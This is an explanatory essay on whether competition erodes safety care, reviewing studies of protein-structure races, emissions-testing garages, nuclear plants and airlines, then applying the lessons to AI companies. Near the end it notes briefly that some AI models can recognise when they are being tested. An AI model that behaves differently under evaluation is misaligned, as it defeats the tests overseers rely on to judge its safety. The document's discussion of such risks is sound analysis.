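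In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists race much as AI companies do, since the first team to publish gets the most credit and teams hide their progress from each other. Each team deposits its result in a public database, which records when the team collected its data and when it submitted the structure. The database also gives every structure objective quality scores, including one for how fine a detail the data can show. The study covers 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein.

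Hill and Stein predicted how often others would cite each protein structure, using facts that scientists knew in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They compared promising proteins (the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (the 10th). Two teams raced for the same protein in about 10% of the promising cases and 6% of the unpromising ones. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, but those structures were about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the 25th percentile.

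Promising proteins might simply be harder to work on. Hill and Stein first adjusted for a protein's size, which strongly predicts quality, and the quality gap shrank by only about 10%. They then turned to structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other teams, so they have less to gain by being first. The study's estimates imply these changes from an unpromising protein to a promising one:

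| | Time taken | Quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teams | 2.5 months less | 0.65 lower |
| Structural-genomics groups | 1.8 months more | 0.26 lower |
| Difference | 4.3 months less | 0.39 lower |

If promising proteins are harder in a way the size adjustment misses, this should lower quality for both kinds of team. The difference between them is then the effect of competition.

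This reasoning fails if the genomics groups were better at handling difficult proteins for some other reason, such as better equipment. A more direct comparison also gives a weaker result. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than other teams, but the quality of their work was almost the same. Hill and Stein attribute the small difference in quality to measurement error, because a race in the database is a poor guide to how threatened the scientists felt. But the effect on speed was still detectable despite the same error.

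Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having early results for a project. Those told that a rival team was probably doing similar work expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that they were probably alone. The first group scored only 3.4% lower on an index of the checks they would do before submitting, although the gap was 5% to 10% for the most demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiment. People may exaggerate their own care in a survey, but taken at face value, the answers suggest that rivalry affects speed much more than checking.

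Other scientists later made up most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. The first improved version appeared after 3.1 years on average, and Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total. A rushed AI model could do harm before anyone fixes it, which is rare for a poor protein structure, although one can delay a new drug.

The field once had an informal way to prevent this kind of race. After a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, usually the most uncertain step, other teams would let it finish the work without competing. The custom broke down as the number of scientists grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

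### Emissions testers with lenient customers

New York requires cars to pass an emissions test at a licensed private garage. The state fixes the price, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Drivers mostly want their cars to pass, but wrongly passing a dirty car harms everyone who breathes its exhaust. Drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth more than $2,000 a year. Competition normally pushes firms to give customers more of what they want, which in this market is less careful testing.

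In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate, or 0.09 points after adjusting for neighbourhood and the car's age, mileage and model. Since 7% of cars failed, even the smaller figure means that about 1 in 100 of the cars that would otherwise fail pass with each extra rival. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

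Garages do not open in random places, so areas with many garages might also have cleaner cars. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. The estimates imply that each additional garage nearby lowered their pass rates by about 0.8 points. Areas with many garages therefore differ in ways that the adjustments miss, but the difference seems to work against the main finding rather than explain it.

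A change in the rules provides further evidence of cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before a test, but the car's computer then reports that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The rules allow two incomplete checks for cars built from 1996 to 2000 but only one for newer cars, so the trick is harder with those. An extra rival raised the pass rate for older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the rate for newer ones. The stricter rule seems to have removed most of the harm from competition without reducing the number of competitors.

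### Nuclear plants after electricity deregulation

Until the late 1990s, American nuclear plants belonged to regulated utilities, which could charge customers enough to cover their costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and almost half of the country's 103 reactors passed to independent companies that sold power at market prices (Davis and Wolfram 2011, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

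Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at nuclear reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not, to separate any effect of the sales from the national trend. The measures included fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure. Hausman found that safety at the sold reactors had, if anything, improved, but unsafe events are so rare that the estimates are imprecise.

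The likely reason is that safety problems can stop a plant from selling power. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes a profit of $20 per megawatt-hour, its owner loses $480,000 for each day it is out of service. A regulated utility has less to lose if it can recover its costs from customers. Careful maintenance therefore served both profit and safety, and the sold plants also produced much more electricity. But in a summary of the study, Hausman (2014) notes that this explanation depends on a strict regulator that can shut down unsafe plants, and that owners might skip repairs at a plant about to close.

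Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods of this research. They found a much smaller improvement in unplanned shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. They disagree about whether safety improved, and neither side reports that it got worse. But nobody can measure the chance of a meltdown directly, and ordinary incidents may be a poor guide to it.

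It is also unclear how much of any effect came from competition. Larger companies bought many of the reactors and may have run them better because they had more experience. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that similar reforms had very different effects on nuclear plants' reliability in different countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Nuclear plants are also not in a race, since an owner gains nothing by finishing a safety check before another plant does.

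### Airlines after 1978

In 1978 the United States stopped controlling air fares and routes but kept its safety rules. According to Moses and Savage, critics argued that competition would make airlines spend less on safety and let in inexperienced companies. The accident record does not show the increase they feared. The economist Nancy Rose projected forward the decline in the accident rate from 1955 to 1977 and found that the rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to the projection or slightly below it, according to a review published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation. Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, found that the large established American airlines were still the safest group in the world. Newer airlines had a higher death risk per flight, but only 3 of the 19 had a fatal accident in seven years, too few to support a firm conclusion.

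The main doubt is whether the pre-1978 trend is the right comparison. If new technology would have made flying safer even faster after 1978, competition could have offset some of that gain without a visible rise in accidents.

Competition might still affect safety by reducing profits. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents and incidents, especially if they were small. This is a correlation, and poor management could cause both low profits and accidents. Madsen later studied 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*). Each 10% deviation above or below the target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident.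 Managers who can just reach a target may have the most reason to cut safety spending, perhaps without noticing the effect. The two studies' results conflict for airlines that are doing very badly, so it is uncertain whether financial distress itself makes flying more dangerous.

### What decides whether competition lowers or raises care

Four conditions could explain why the results differ.

| Field | Do customers reward care? | Does a failure cost the firm much? | Does being first pay? | Is there an enforced minimum? | Apparent effect of competition |
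|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Only partly | No | Yes | Barely | Less care |
| Emissions tests | No | Rarely | No | Weak for older cars | Less care with older cars |
| Nuclear plants | No | Yes | No | Yes | No harm found |
| Airlines | Yes, but they cannot inspect the planes | Yes | Little | Yes | No harm found |

Four fields are too few to show which condition matters most, since each differs from the others in several ways. Comparisons within a field are more convincing. The comparison with structural-genomics groups suggests that care falls less when being first matters less. The results for newer cars in New York suggest that a test that is hard to cheat can prevent the harm. The evidence on customers comes from luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages and whose pass rates did not rise with the number of rivals. The idea that costly failures make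 firms careful rests mainly on Hausman's explanation for the nuclear results, which the study did not test separately.

#### Customers

Customers of AI companies want some kinds of safety and dislike others. A business that lets a model edit its files wants one that will not delete them by mistake, so competition should make models more reliable in this respect. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons protects the public, but a customer notices it mainly when it blocks a harmless request. Anthropic's customers have already complained about refusals. Competition could therefore make a model better for its users while making it more dangerous for everyone else.

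Replacing competition with cooperation would not solve this problem by itself. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold exhaust-cleaning fluid in their diesel cars, because large tanks take up boot space that buyers value, and the smaller tanks led to more pollution. An agreement between AI companies could also reduce safeguards that their customers dislike, unless it set a minimum standard and someone outside the companies checked that they met it.

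#### The cost of failure

A public failure can be expensive for an AI company, and OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. But liability is a weaker threat when the harm is hard to trace or exceeds what the company could pay. AI companies also have no equivalent of the inspectors who regularly visit nuclear plants and can order a shutdown before an accident. On this condition, AI companies have stronger reasons to be careful than New York's garages, which seldom lose their licences, but probably weaker ones than the owners of nuclear plants.

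#### The reward for being first

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a scientific race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. An earlier version (2023) found that they were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all. If a penalty this modest is enough to make scientists hurry, AI companies do not need to expect a decisive advantage before they rush. Company leaders who expect a late firm to lose heavily still have a reason to hurry, even though Bing gained little from its lead over Bard.

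#### An enforced minimum

AI companies differ most from airlines and nuclear plants on this condition. California's law mostly holds developers to promises they wrote themselves, and the White House Accord is voluntary. The New York results suggest that a required test would also have to be hard to cheat. But AI developers run many of their own tests, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

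#### Weaker competitors

Newly opened garages raised their pass rates by about 0.29 points for each nearby rival, roughly four times as much as established ones. Two-fifths of new garages closed within a year, so they had little to lose by taking risks. In Rose's study, the link between low profits and accidents was also strongest among small airlines. If AI companies behave similarly, pressure on safety would be greatest at those that are behind or short of money. xAI's late system card for Grok 4 and its low safety grades fit this pattern. But DeepSeek and Meta received the same overall grade in December 2025 despite very different resources, and a founder's attitude to risk may matter more than a company's place in the race.
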